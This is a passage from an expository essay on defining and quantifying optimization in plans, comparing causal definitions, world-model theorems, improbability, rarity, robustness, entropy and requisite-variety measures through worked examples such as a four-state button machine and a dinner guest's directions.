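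The causal definition therefore applies most naturally to the planner and the plan together. But the host's ability to write a better letter is irrelevant to what this one will bring about once the guest has it.

### Before and after handover

The two questions correspond to a distinction in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) between interventions made before and after agents settle on their decision rules. In the paper's example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system decides whether to offer a job. A degree can signal that the worker is hard-working. If a lottery determines who goes and the firm knows this, the signal disappears, and the firm's best rule is to offer everyone a job. If someone forces the worker to go without the firm's knowledge, the firm keeps its old rule. To predict an intervention's effect, one changes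 the game before solving it if the agents know about the intervention, and after solving it if they don't.

Hammond and colleagues point out that the difference depends on what the agents know when they decide, not on the order of events. The same applies to plans. If the junction closed on Monday and the host wrote his letter on Tuesday without hearing of it, the closure counts as coming after handover, because he could not take it into account. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where each agent sees only some of the interventions. A planner and an executor are usually in this position. For example, the guest on the platform can see a cancellation that the host knows nothing about.

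Suppose that, in the mouse example, a planner writes an instruction for an executor on the ice, and the cheese later shifts from being usually on the right to usually on the left. A fixed plan has to name a side, while an adaptive plan might tell the executor to look for the cheese and go toward it, which works whenever the executor doesn't slip.

| | World as expected | Cheese moves, planner knows | Cheese moves after handover |
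|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | "Go right": 70% | "Go left": 70% | "Go right": 30% |
| Adaptive plan | "Go to the cheese": 75% | "Go to the cheese": 75% | "Go to the cheese": 75% |

A plan picked at random between left and right would succeed 50 per cent of the time in every column. The fixed plan does worse than that once the cheese has moved. Its planner still passes the causal test, because the planner would have written a different instruction if it had known about the move. A planner can therefore pass the causal test even when its plan is not robust to disturbance.

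Robustness and the causal definitions can also disagree in the other direction, when a plan is robust but, like the rock in the pipe, was not aimed at the outcome. Suppose that, instead of a letter, the host sends an old invitation card that advises guests to take the first train of the day. The line is left over from a morning wedding, and nobody has looked at it since. A guest who follows it normally arrives before noon, and hardly any cancellation or diversion could delay her past eight. The card's advice is far more robust than picking a train at random. Yet the card would have carried the same line if the evening trains had been perfectly reliable, or if dinner had been at ten. Whoever wrote the line was aiming at a wedding, so even the process that created it was not aimed at the dinner.

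The answers agree when the plan contains instructions to observe the change in question and respond to it. The executor then makes the adjustment that an informed planner would have made, which changes the behaviour and preserves the outcome. In the adaptive row, the planner writes the same text whether or not it knows about the change, because the plan already covers it. Comparing texts would therefore show the planner adapting only if the disturbance were outside the plan, such as ice so slippery that the executor should walk away from the cheese to reach it.

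Changing the world before handover can also reveal influences on a plan that its robustness doesn't show. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis had concluded that this design was safe because the system would have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. But if the designers fitted the model to past users' clicks, a change in how content shifts people's opinions would change the model and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the system may be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

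A similar experiment bears on the distinction Ngo wanted to draw between the cooperative and adversarial components of a plan. It would test whether the planner would write something different for readers who were easier to persuade but just as able to carry out the steps. A difference would suggest that the effect on readers had shaped the plan, but it wouldn't prove manipulation, because a considerate planner also leaves out reassurance that a reader doesn't need.

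### What the world-model theorems prove

Two theorems seem to suggest that if a plan survives many disturbances, its planner must have understood them well. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition behind the earlier theorem. An agent that keeps control of an outcome despite disturbances must have learned how the outcome's immediate causes affect it, then how their own causes affect them, and so on through everything upstream.

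*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result for tasks with a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that doesn't itself alter the environment. It considers interventions that set, shift or otherwise transform one variable without reference to the others, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which intervention has occurred and responds with a decision rule for it. If the agent's rules are optimal for every such mixture, then for almost all of these tasks an observer can use the rules alone to work out the entire causal graph of the variables that affect the agent's score, directly or indirectly, along with its probabilities. If the rules are slightly worse than optimal, the observer gets an approximate graph, which may omit weak causal links.

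Richens and Everitt's proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose someone bets on which of two boxes contains the cheese and always picks the likelier one. The cheese is in the right-hand box 90 per cent of the time, so she bets on the right. An experimenter announces that he will put the cheese in the left-hand box in some fraction of trials. She switches when that fraction passes 4/9, because at 4/9 the chance that the cheese is on the right is (1 − 4/9) × 0.9 = 0.5. An observer who knows only where she switched can calculate the 0.9. The proof uses many such switches to reconstruct variables that the agent never sees directly.

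Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment, which brings it closer to carrying out a plan.

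Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead and leave the world alone. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and its probabilities don't change over time. The agent accepts sequences of up to *n* subgoals, and alternatives between such sequences. For each one, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. From its choices an observer can estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

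√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 51, the error is at most 0.10 for an agent that always matches the best success rate (δ = 0), and at most about 0.14 for an agent that achieves only half that rate.

The observer again offers a choice, asking the agent either to press a button and then cross the ice 100 times with at most *k* slips, or to pull a lever and then cross it 100 times with more than *k* slips. The agent's first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If it switches from lever to button when *k* is around 25, the chance of slipping on each crossing is about a quarter. But Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that needs to get only the very next state right, even if the agent is optimal.

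Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later removed the requirements that the agent see the full state of its environment and never randomise. These results don't show that the agent consults a model when it acts, and Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that its policy encodes one.

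### From a robust plan back to its planner

Both theorems concern agents that respond to many situations. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the shared setup as a mapping from a known task or environment to a policy, which an observer queries at different inputs. A written plan is the output for one input. A single bet on the right-hand box shows that the bettor thinks the right is more likely, but an observer can infer the 0.9 only by seeing when she switches.

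A robust plan might make up for this by working in many situations at once, although no fixed plan can be best in every environment that Richens and Everitt consider. They allow for an agent that copes with every change without being told which has occurred, but they assume that the best decision rule differs between environments. The old invitation card does almost as well as possible on every disturbed evening, though its printer knew nothing about trains. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the first train is a good choice whatever goes wrong later, and the theorem excludes tasks like that. A fixed plan that survives many disturbances consists of steps for which they hardly matter, and finding those steps may take careful modelling or none at all.

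The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) does not fill the gap, although people often quote it as proving that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises a system's disorder must respond deterministically to the system's state. That response could be the same in every state. A fixed plan responds in this way, and calling it a model of the disturbances would make the word "model" meaningless.

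The inference is better for adaptive plans, though neither theorem covers a single adaptive plan. If a plan prescribes a near-best response to each of several disturbances, and the responses differ, a reader can learn from it how the world works. From the adaptive directions, a reader can learn that a coach leaves from the square and that the water tower comes within half an hour. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) quantifies this for a plan that lists one action for each state. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are mⁿ such plans. If every environment is equally likely at the start, each plan is the best one in an equal share of them. Learning which plan is best therefore gives n log₂ m bits about the environment, where each bit halves the possibilities.

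For 10 states and 4 actions, this comes to 20 bits of information about a world that takes 360 separate probabilities to describe. The figure assumes that the plan is exactly optimal and that the executor can always see the current state. It doesn't measure robustness, because it is the same whether the choice of plan affects success greatly or only slightly.

Even when a plan contains knowledge of the disturbances, as Soares's startup plan would, the planner may not have that knowledge. A host who copied the adaptive directions from a neighbour would pass on the neighbour's knowledge of the coaches without having it himself. One could test whether he has it by changing something the directions don't cover and asking him for new directions.

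## How can the optimization in a plan be put into a number?

Harwood, Faustino and Altair used bits to measure how much a reader can learn from a plan. Other researchers have used them to measure how strongly a process steers toward an outcome, and have proposed several formulas that give different results even for very simple plans. These formulas are easier to compare on a small machine than on the dinner, because nobody can list every way an evening might go.

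Suppose the machine shows one of four states, numbered 0 to 3, and has two buttons. Button *a* moves it to the next state, or from 3 back to 0. Button *b* moves it from 3 to 0 and does nothing in the other states. The target is state 0, and the planner expects the machine to start in state 1. A fixed plan is a string of button letters, which the executor presses from left to right.

Starting from state 1, the plans *aaa*, *aab* and *baaabaaab* all succeed if everything goes as expected. *aaa* leads through states 2 and 3 to 0, and so does *aab*, because *b* also takes 3 to 0. The long plan reaches 0 after four presses, leaves it, and returns on the last press.

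### The improbability of the outcome

Several later proposals start from a formula that Yudkowsky published in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. One ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and finds what share of them are at least as good as the one that happened:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

Halving the share adds one bit. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because 2/8 of the outcomes are at least as good. Yudkowsky took the logarithm because the shares get very small. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

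On the machine, only one state in four is as good as state 0, so all three plans score 2 bits from the expected start. The formula is applied to the outcome of a single run, which is the same for all three.

The score also depends on which outcomes one counts as possible. Suppose the display could also show the numbers 4 to 7, though no button ever leads to them. State 0 would then be one outcome in eight, and the same presses would score 3 bits instead of 2. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, proposes replacing the count with the *default probability* of doing at least as well, which is in effect the baseline of the dinner example. Numbers that never appear then have no weight, and the score returns to 2 bits if the four real states are equally likely by default.

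But the score depends on the default, which somebody has to choose. If the default is leaving the machine alone in state 1, the machine never reaches 0, so the baseline probability is zero and any success scores infinitely many bits. If the default is three random presses, two of the eight possible strings (*aaa* and *aab*) reach 0 from state 1, which gives 2 bits. With nine random presses, 140 of the 512 strings reach it, so *baaabaaab* scores 1.87 bits.

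One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that an observer who knew everything would never be surprised, and so would see nothing as an optimizer. Another replied that surprise is measured against the assumption that no optimizer is present, whatever the observer believes. The reply seems right for plans. Someone who understands the buttons can foresee that *baaabaaab* will end in 0, and can still work out how often the machine would reach 0 without that plan.

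Yudkowsky also treated the bits as evidence, since an outcome that is very improbable without an optimizer suggests that there was one. But a commenter pointed out that if any optimizer that might be present would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

The bits don't measure difficulty either. Another reader imagined two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits for the same effort. This is awkward if the bits are meant to measure an agent's skill, but it matters less if they are meant to measure plans, because then we are interested in the outcomes the presses lead to.

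### Rarity among plans

The same 2008 post contains a version for plans. If one knows what a plan would lead to, or can measure its consequences repeatedly, one can give it a score for its average result. The next step is to ask how rare such a score is:

rarity = −log₂ (plans that do at least as well ÷ all possible plans)

This adds little when the machine always starts in state 1. Two of the eight three-letter plans work, so *aaa* and *aab* score 2 bits each, and the long plan scores 1.87 bits.

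The three plans get different scores if the four starting states are equally likely. From starts 0, 1, 2 and 3, *aaa* ends in 3, 0, 1 and 2, so it works from one start. The plan *aab* ends in 2, 0, 0 and 1, so it works from two. The long plan works from all four. Its first *b* moves the machine out of 3, leaving 0, 1 or 2 as the possible states. The next three presses turn these into 3, 0 and 1, and the second *b* leaves only 0 and 1. Three more presses turn those into 3 and 0, and the last *b* takes both to 0.

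Six of the eight three-letter plans do at least as well as *aaa*, so its score is 0.42 bits. Three of the eight do at least as well as *aab*, so its score is 1.42 bits. Of the 512 nine-letter plans, only *baaabaaab* always works, so its score is 9 bits.

A score of nine bits is some evidence that somebody selected the plan with care, but the score depends heavily on which plans are on the list. Six of the 1,024 ten-letter plans always work, so a perfect plan on that list scores only 7.4 bits. With much longer plans, almost every random string contains *baaabaaab*, after which the starting state no longer matters. About two in seven very long strings therefore end in state 0 from every starting state, so a plan that does this scores only 1.8 bits.

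Another list contains adaptive plans, which say for each of the four states whether to press *a*, press *b* or stop. There are 81 such plans, and two of them always stop at 0 (they differ only in which button to press in state 3), so each earns 5.3 bits. The plans that earn 9, 7.4, 5.3 and 1.8 bits all succeed every time, so the differences in their scores don't reflect how well they work. Rarity measures how long a random search of a particular list would take to find a plan as good.

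Yudkowsky noted a related effect, that people give a solution little credit if it seems obvious to them, however hard a chimpanzee would find it. Someone who has seen that *b* merges two states and *aaa* lines up the next pair may find the nine-letter plan obvious too.

### The probability of success

Robustness avoids the problem of listing plans. It needs only a list of disturbances and their weights:

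robustness = sum of the weights of the disturbances under which the plan reaches the target

With four equally likely starts, the robustness of *aaa*, *aab* and *baaabaaab* is 25, 50 and 100 per cent. In the terms of *The ground of optimization*, robustness measures how much of the basin a plan covers. On a larger machine, one would have to estimate robustness from a sample of runs, with a margin of error.

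If nobody touches the machine, it is in state 0 a quarter of the time, so the margins over this baseline are 0, 25 and 75 percentage points. Using a random string of the same length instead gives a baseline of about 28 per cent for three letters and 29 per cent for nine, and *aaa* then does slightly worse than random pressing.

Success can be measured in bits by averaging Yudkowsky's formula over many runs, as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel do, but this gives *aaa* half a bit for doing exactly as well as leaving the machine alone. A run that ends in 0 scores 2 bits and any other run scores none, so the three plans average 0.5, 1 and 2 bits.

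Averages of this kind can also favour a gamble even when its average value is lower. The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), gives an example with three outcomes, equally likely by default, whose values are 0, 3 and 4. An action that always achieves the middle outcome has an average value of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that achieves the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an average value of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher because the formula uses the order of the outcomes and ignores the distances between their values.

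MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that took the distances into account. Their first attempt measured value upward from the worst outcome, then calculated what share of the default expected value came from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding one sufficiently terrible outcome to the list could push the score arbitrarily close to zero, even if that outcome had no chance of happening.

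*Optimisation Measures* then formally lists the properties a good measure should have. Small changes in the inputs should not make the score jump. The score should not depend on the units or the zero point of the values. It should be zero if the average value is the same as the default average, and higher if the average value is higher. The score of an uncertain result should be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, as in Claude Shannon's theory of information. The post proves that any measure with all these properties is just expected value, shifted so that the default scores zero and multiplied by some scale factor.

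This disappointed them, because they had hoped for something as new as Shannon's measure of information. The result is more welcome for plans. If a plan can only reach its target or miss it, its expected value is its probability of success. The proof then leads to the margin of robustness over the baseline, multiplied by a factor that may depend on the baseline and the target but not on the plan. This is a decent case for reporting the unscaled margin.

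Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging requirement instead. His measure starts from the default probabilities *p* and asks for the smallest change to them that would produce an average result at least as good as the plan's. To measure the size of the change, it uses a standard quantity from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

score = the smallest value of Σ p(x) log₂ ( p(x) ÷ p′(x) )

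Here *p′* can be any set of probabilities that does at least as well as the plan. The idea is attractive because a plan gets no credit for wasted motion. With the untouched machine as the default, *aaa* scores 0 and *aab* scores 0.19 bits. But *baaabaaab* scores infinity, because it never ends in some of the states that the default allows, and the formula divides by their new probability, which is zero. Swapping *p* and *p′* gives scores of 0, 0.21 and 2 bits, which look more sensible. *Optimisation Measures* says that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only one option for measuring the change. Giving perfect plans a finite score requires either a different measure or swapping the terms.

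### Uncertainty about the final state

A plan that works from many starts also makes the end more predictable than the beginning. Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, describes optimization this way. Building materials may lie almost anywhere at first, but if someone is building a house to a plan, they end up in a narrow set of arrangements. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

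H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of state *x*. The score of a plan is the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end.

Four equally likely starting states have an entropy of 2 bits. After *aaa*, all four states are still equally likely, so the plan removes no entropy. After *aab*, state 0 has probability 1/2 and states 1 and 2 have 1/4 each, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the plan removes 0.5 bits. The long plan removes the full 2 bits.

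Entropy doesn't depend on the target, though. If one more *a* follows *baaabaaab*, the machine always ends in state 1. That ten-letter plan also removes 2 bits of uncertainty, but its robustness for state 0 is zero. Uncertainty removed therefore can't replace a test for a particular target, but it is useful when you don't yet know what a plan is for and want to find out whether it forces *any* narrow result.

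Daniel C points out that uncertainty can't simply vanish, because the laws of physics are reversible at the finest level. Whatever leaves one part of the world must go somewhere else, perhaps as waste heat into the surroundings or into the memory of whoever is doing the optimizing. (An agent that already has information about the system can also use that information to put it in order, without adding to the uncertainty anywhere.)

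Pressing *a* only shuffles the states, so one can always work out which state the machine was in before. Pressing *b* takes both 3 and 0 to 0, so the display no longer shows which it was, and a physical machine would have to release that information into its surroundings, for instance as heat. So *aaa* removes nothing, and every reduction in the other two plans happens at a *b*.

Under an adaptive plan, by comparison, the executor reads the state and presses *a* until it shows 0. This plan never uses *b*, yet it always succeeds and removes 2 bits from the machine. From starts 0, 1, 2 and 3, the executor presses *a* zero, three, two and one times respectively. The 2 bits have moved into the executor's memory, because anyone who remembers the number of presses can tell where the machine started.

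### Freezing the responses

On robustness and on uncertainty removed, the adaptive plan ties with *baaabaaab*, although only the adaptive plan responds to anything. J Bostock, in a series of posts called *Defining Optimization in a Deeper Way*, proposed a measure that separates them. It applies to a network of causes with a candidate optimizer *A*, an earlier quantity *p* and a later quantity *f*. One changes *p* slightly and sees how far *f* moves, once with *A* free to respond and once with *A* frozen, doing exactly what it would have done without the change:

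Op = −log₂ | (change in f with A free) ÷ (change in f with A frozen) |

Strictly, both changes are derivatives with respect to *p*. Bostock uses natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the result in bits. The absolute value is needed because *f* may move in opposite directions in the two cases, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

Suppose a slightly open window would cool a room by 4 degrees if the heating stayed the same, but cools it by only 1 degree because a thermostat turns the heating up. The ratio of actual cooling to cooling with unchanged heating is 1/4, so the thermostat scores 2 bits. If the thermostat did not respond, the ratio would be 1 and the score would be zero. If it caused the room to cool by more than 4 degrees, the score would be negative.

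The formula doesn't directly fit the four-state machine, because the machine's state can't change by a small amount. Moving the start from 1 to 2 doesn't change where *baaabaaab* ends, whether or not the responses are frozen, so the ratio is 0 ÷ 0. But the comparison still works with entropy in place of the derivatives. From the expected start, the adaptive plan leads the executor to press *aaa*, so freezing the responses means pressing *aaa* from every start. Success then falls from 100 per cent to 25, and the final uncertainty rises from 0 bits to 2, so the plan's responses remove 2 bits of uncertainty.

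The same comparison gives zero for any fixed plan, because a fixed plan has no responses to freeze. *Baaabaaab* and *aaa* therefore both score zero, even though *baaabaaab* always works and *aaa* works a quarter of the time. The measure captures correction during execution but not what the planner built in beforehand, such as the aim of a snake's strike.

Bostock wanted a definition that didn't need a "null action" for comparison, since different null actions give different answers. Freezing removes that choice but requires choosing what to freeze. Bostock returned to the idea in a 2023 post, *Differential Optimization Reframes and Generalizes Utility-Maximization*, and acknowledged there that the candidate optimizer was more or less arbitrary. Bostock suggested starting with a large candidate and removing pieces one at a time to see which matter. For a written plan, the executor's choice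 of buttons is at least an obvious candidate. The score then depends on both the plan and the executor, because an executor who can't read the display gets nothing from the instruction to watch it.

The measures disagree about the four plans as follows. The first column assumes the expected start and the others assume four equally likely starts.

| Plan | Improbability of outcome | Rarity among plans | Robustness | Uncertainty removed | Lost when responses freeze |
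|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aaa* | 2 bits | 0.42 bits | 25% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| *aab* | 2 bits | 1.42 bits | 50% | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| *baaabaaab* | 2 bits | 9 bits | 100% | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Press *a* until it shows 0 | 2 bits | 5.3 bits | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The rarity figures compare each fixed plan with other plans of the same length, and the adaptive plan with the 81 plans that give one instruction per state.

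### Other disturbances, other scores

So far the only disturbance has been a different start. Suppose instead that the machine starts in state 1 and someone moves it to a random state while the executor is carrying out *baaabaaab*. The plan succeeds with probability 3/4 if this happens between the first and second *b*, 1/2 if it happens between the second and third, and 1/4 if it happens after the last, the same as for a machine in a random state with no buttons pressed. Each *b* helps merge the states, and the disturbance undoes that merging when fewer presses remain to repeat it. If the disturbance is equally likely to come at any of the ten moments from before the first press to after the last, the plan's robustness is 62.5 per cent.

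The adaptive plan doesn't weaken in this way. It succeeds after a move at any time before the executor stops. After that, its success rate also drops to 1/4, though an executor told to keep watching could correct for even a later move. Fixed plans may not always be at a disadvantage here, but the plans that tied at 100 per cent do not tie under every disturbance set.

The probabilities given to the starting states also matter. The plan *bbb* works from starts 0 and 3, so its robustness over four equally likely starts is 50 per cent, the same as that of *aab*. Both plans also remove half a bit of uncertainty. But suppose the machine starts in state 1, as expected, 70 per cent of the time, and in each of the other states 10 per cent of the time. The robustness of *aab* rises to 80 per cent and that of *bbb* falls to 20 per cent. The starting entropy falls to 1.36 bits, and even *baaabaaab*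 can't remove more than that. When the start is certain, there is no uncertainty to remove, so even a perfect plan scores zero on the entropy measure.

The disturbance can also be a mistake by the executor. Suppose the machine always starts in state 1 and the executor presses the wrong button exactly once, at a random point. *Aaa* and *aab* then each succeed in one case out of three, so *aab* no longer has any advantage. *Baaabaaab* still succeeds after six of its nine possible mistakes. Similarly, a host who tests directions against cancelled trains learns little about how well they would work for a guest who misreads them.

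The scores also depend on the target. If state 1 is as good as state 0, the robustness of *aaa* over four equally likely starts doubles to 50 per cent and that of *aab* rises to 75 per cent. But half of all untouched machines now count as successes, so the plans' margins over that baseline are still 0 and 25 points. Yudkowsky's formula gives 1 bit instead of 2 to any plan that ends in either state.

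### Is any choice privileged?

*Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, states that there is not yet a generally accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Among the difficult cases, it lists the old objection that one can declare whatever a system did to have been its target, which would make every system a perfect optimizer. Utility functions have the same problem, since any series of choices is optimal under some utility function.

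Yudkowsky answered that a goal is worth mentioning only if it shortens the total description of what one observes. If someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string, one could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string. But specifying that goal takes 30 bits and saves only the 30 bits needed to report the flips, so the description gets no shorter.

Disturbances make this answer useful. If one run of the machine ends in state 0, naming the target takes 2 bits and saves 2, so there is no gain. If ten runs from random starts all end in 0, reporting each final state separately takes 20 bits, while naming the target once takes 2. With *aaa*, the final state changes from run to run, so naming any single state as the target brings no gain.

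The objection comes back if the target may refer to the start. *Aaa* always leaves the machine one state behind where it began, so it reaches that target from every starting state, and the target has a short description. Every fixed plan for this machine links each start to one end, so each is perfectly robust for some target of this kind. Counting bits of description excludes many such targets but not this one, which is a real regularity in what *aaa* does. It seems better to say that *aaa* is robust for moving the machine back one state, and that this doesn't help someone who needs it in state 0. A tester who names the target before the runs can't be misled in this way. The Dovetail page doesn't present the objection as a serious threat, and Alex Altair calls the problem solved in a comment on his *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023), but on both accounts a good definition has to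 deal with it.

Yudkowsky added a condition, like the one Dennett illustrated with the lectern, that there must be no better description that doesn't mention optimization. The four-state machine fails this condition because its every step is easy to predict. Soares's startup plan would meet it, since one could predict the wealth without predicting the meetings. The condition affects whether "optimization" is a helpful word for what a plan does, but it doesn't change the robustness figure.

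The baseline is harder to settle. Altair's draft describes a rocket that brings samples from a distant planet back to Earth. One could compare its landing place with every point in a region of space that contains both planets, or only with the places it had enough fuel to reach. The more the observer assumes, the less surprising the landing is and the fewer bits it scores. Altair concludes that there isn't always an objective way to choose. He also uses relative scores, which subtract the bits of the starting state from those of the final one, so a rocket already on Earth scores nothing for staying there. For the machine, the adaptive plan would likewise score nothing when it starts in state 0 and nobody presses anything.

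Daniel C hopes to remove the observer from part of the problem. The entropy of a system depends on the probabilities an observer assigns to its states, but its capacity to do physical work surely doesn't change when the observer revises them. He therefore prefers *algorithmic entropy*, which in the simplest case is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the system's exact state. A gas with all its particles in one corner has a short description regardless of who observes it. The length depends somewhat on the programming language, though he cites arguments that the effect is small for realistic computers.

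Algorithmic entropy may well be the right quantity for physics, but it doesn't help much with plans. Small differences between description languages would outweigh any difference between four states. More importantly, algorithmic entropy describes the state a system is in, while robustness depends on what would have happened from other states, and someone still has to decide which of those count. A state with a short description also isn't necessarily the target, since a factory reduced to an even layer of dust may be simpler to describe than a working one.

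Mathematics alone probably cannot single out a target, disturbance set and baseline, but people who ask about a plan usually have a decision to make, and that decision settles most of these choices. A buyer of the four-state machine who knows how often it arrives in each state has a disturbance set. If the alternative to following the plan is to leave the machine as it came, that is the baseline. Someone else may have different machines or another alternative, and will get different numbers for the same plan.

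## Can a plan fixed in advance withstand disturbances, or must it adapt?

On the four-state machine, a fixed plan of nine presses worked from every start because one of the buttons sends two different states to the same place. The dinner guest has no comparable action that makes up for a cancelled train. How well a fixed plan copes with disturbances therefore depends on how its environment responds to its steps. Two results about control, one from the 1950s and one from 2000, put limits on this.

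### What an observation is worth

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. His *law of requisite variety* applies to anything that responds to disturbances in order to keep an outcome steady. If two disturbances push the outcome in different directions and meet the same response, the outcomes still differ, and the control is imperfect. Perfect control therefore needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes the law as

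V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, the number of distinct possibilities, measured here in bits. V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses, and V(E) the variety that remains in the outcome. K is *buffering*, the variety that disappears without any response. Suppose eight mishaps would each delay the dinner guest by a different amount (3 bits). If the directions contain four different responses (2 bits) and nothing buffers the delays, at least 1 bit remains, which means at least two possible arrival times. A fixed plan contains only one response (0 bits), so only buffering can reduce the variety.

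People often shorten the law to "only variety can destroy variety". Principia Cybernetica Web objects that this leaves out buffering. A bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons may have only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. These are normally enough to get it to a good spot, though its surroundings can go wrong in far more than two ways.

Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected his law with a theorem of Shannon's on how much error a correction channel can remove from a noisy message. The physicists Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, later used Shannon's quantities to work out how much an observation can add to what a controller could do without one:

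ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

X is the system's starting state, and C is the action the controller chooses. H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used for the four-state machine, and ΔH is the amount by which it falls. ΔH_open is the largest fall the available actions can produce under open-loop control, in which the controller chooses without looking. ΔH_closed is the fall when the choice may depend on an observation. I(X;C), the *mutual information*, is the number of bits someone would learn about the starting state by seeing only the action. It equals H(X) + H(C) − H(X,C), where H(X,C) is the uncertainty about the state and the action together. It is zero for a fixed plan, because the action is the same whatever the starting state.

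Each bit of observation therefore lets a plan remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than the best blind action does. If the four-state machine has only button *a*, pressing it only shuffles the states, so ΔH_open is zero and no fixed plan removes any of the 2 bits of uncertainty. An executor who reads the display gets 2 bits, which is exactly enough to remove all the uncertainty.

Touchette and Lloyd's own example amounts to a coin hidden under a cup. Someone who wants heads can turn the coin over or leave it alone. If both sides are equally likely, neither action makes heads more likely. Choosing at random doesn't help either, and if the coin was already more likely to show heads, a random choice makes the result less certain. One clear look at the coin gives 1 bit of information, which is enough to get heads every time. Touchette and Lloyd's longer *Information-theoretic approach to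 the study of control systems* allows the look to be unreliable. If it shows the wrong side 11 per cent of the time, it gives half a bit of information, and half a bit of uncertainty remains.

Touchette and Lloyd define ΔH_open as the most entropy that a blind action could remove from *any* starting probabilities, not just the actual ones. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be under any of four cups. One lever moves it from cup 2 to cup 1 and otherwise does nothing. Another moves it to cup 1 from cup 3 or 4, but also moves it from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. Pulled blind, either lever removes half a bit. Someone who learns whether the ball is under one of cups 1 and 2 or one of cups 3 and 4 gains 1 bit, and can then bring it to cup 1 every time, which removes 2 bits. This is more than half a bit plus the 1 bit gained, but the bound still holds because the first lever removes a full bit when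 the ball is equally likely to be under cup 1 or 2. An observation can therefore help by creating a situation in which a blind action works well.

The bound covers one action after one observation, though *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a similar result for repeated actions. It is an upper limit, and an executor can fall short of it by looking at the wrong thing or ignoring what he sees. Because entropy does not depend on the target, the bound limits how predictable the outcome can become but does not show whether it is the right one. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a class of cost functions, which score outcomes by how bad they are.

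### When every step makes things worse

Touchette and Lloyd sort actions into three kinds. One-to-one actions, such as turning a coin over, rearrange the possibilities and leave uncertainty unchanged. Many-to-one actions merge possibilities and reduce uncertainty. One-to-many actions have unpredictable results and can increase uncertainty. A fixed plan can make the outcome more certain than the starting state only if some of its steps merge possibilities.

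In some systems every available action increases the uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a formula that researchers often use to study chaos,

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ),

with r set to 3.7825. If x is exactly at a certain value near 0.7355, it stays there forever, but any small error grows until x wanders over a wide range. From step 50 to step 150, a controller measured x whenever it came close to that value and changed r slightly in proportion to the error. This held x in place. When the controller stopped, the wandering began again at once.

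Here ΔH_open is negative, so the controller must gather information at each step just to keep the uncertainty from growing. A planner who knew the starting value precisely could list the adjustments in advance, but the list wouldn't work for long. If errors double at every step, knowing the starting value to one part in a million keeps the list accurate for about 20 steps, and knowing it a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more.

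### Routes with room to spare

A fixed plan can still reach a wide target. Suppose the guest's journey takes an hour, plus a delay that is equally likely to be anything from nothing to an hour. She arrives by eight half the time if she sets out at 6:30, and always if she sets out at 6:00. Leaving earlier doesn't reduce the entropy of her arrival time, which still varies over a full hour, but it raises the plan's robustness from 50 to 100 per cent because that whole hour now falls before eight.

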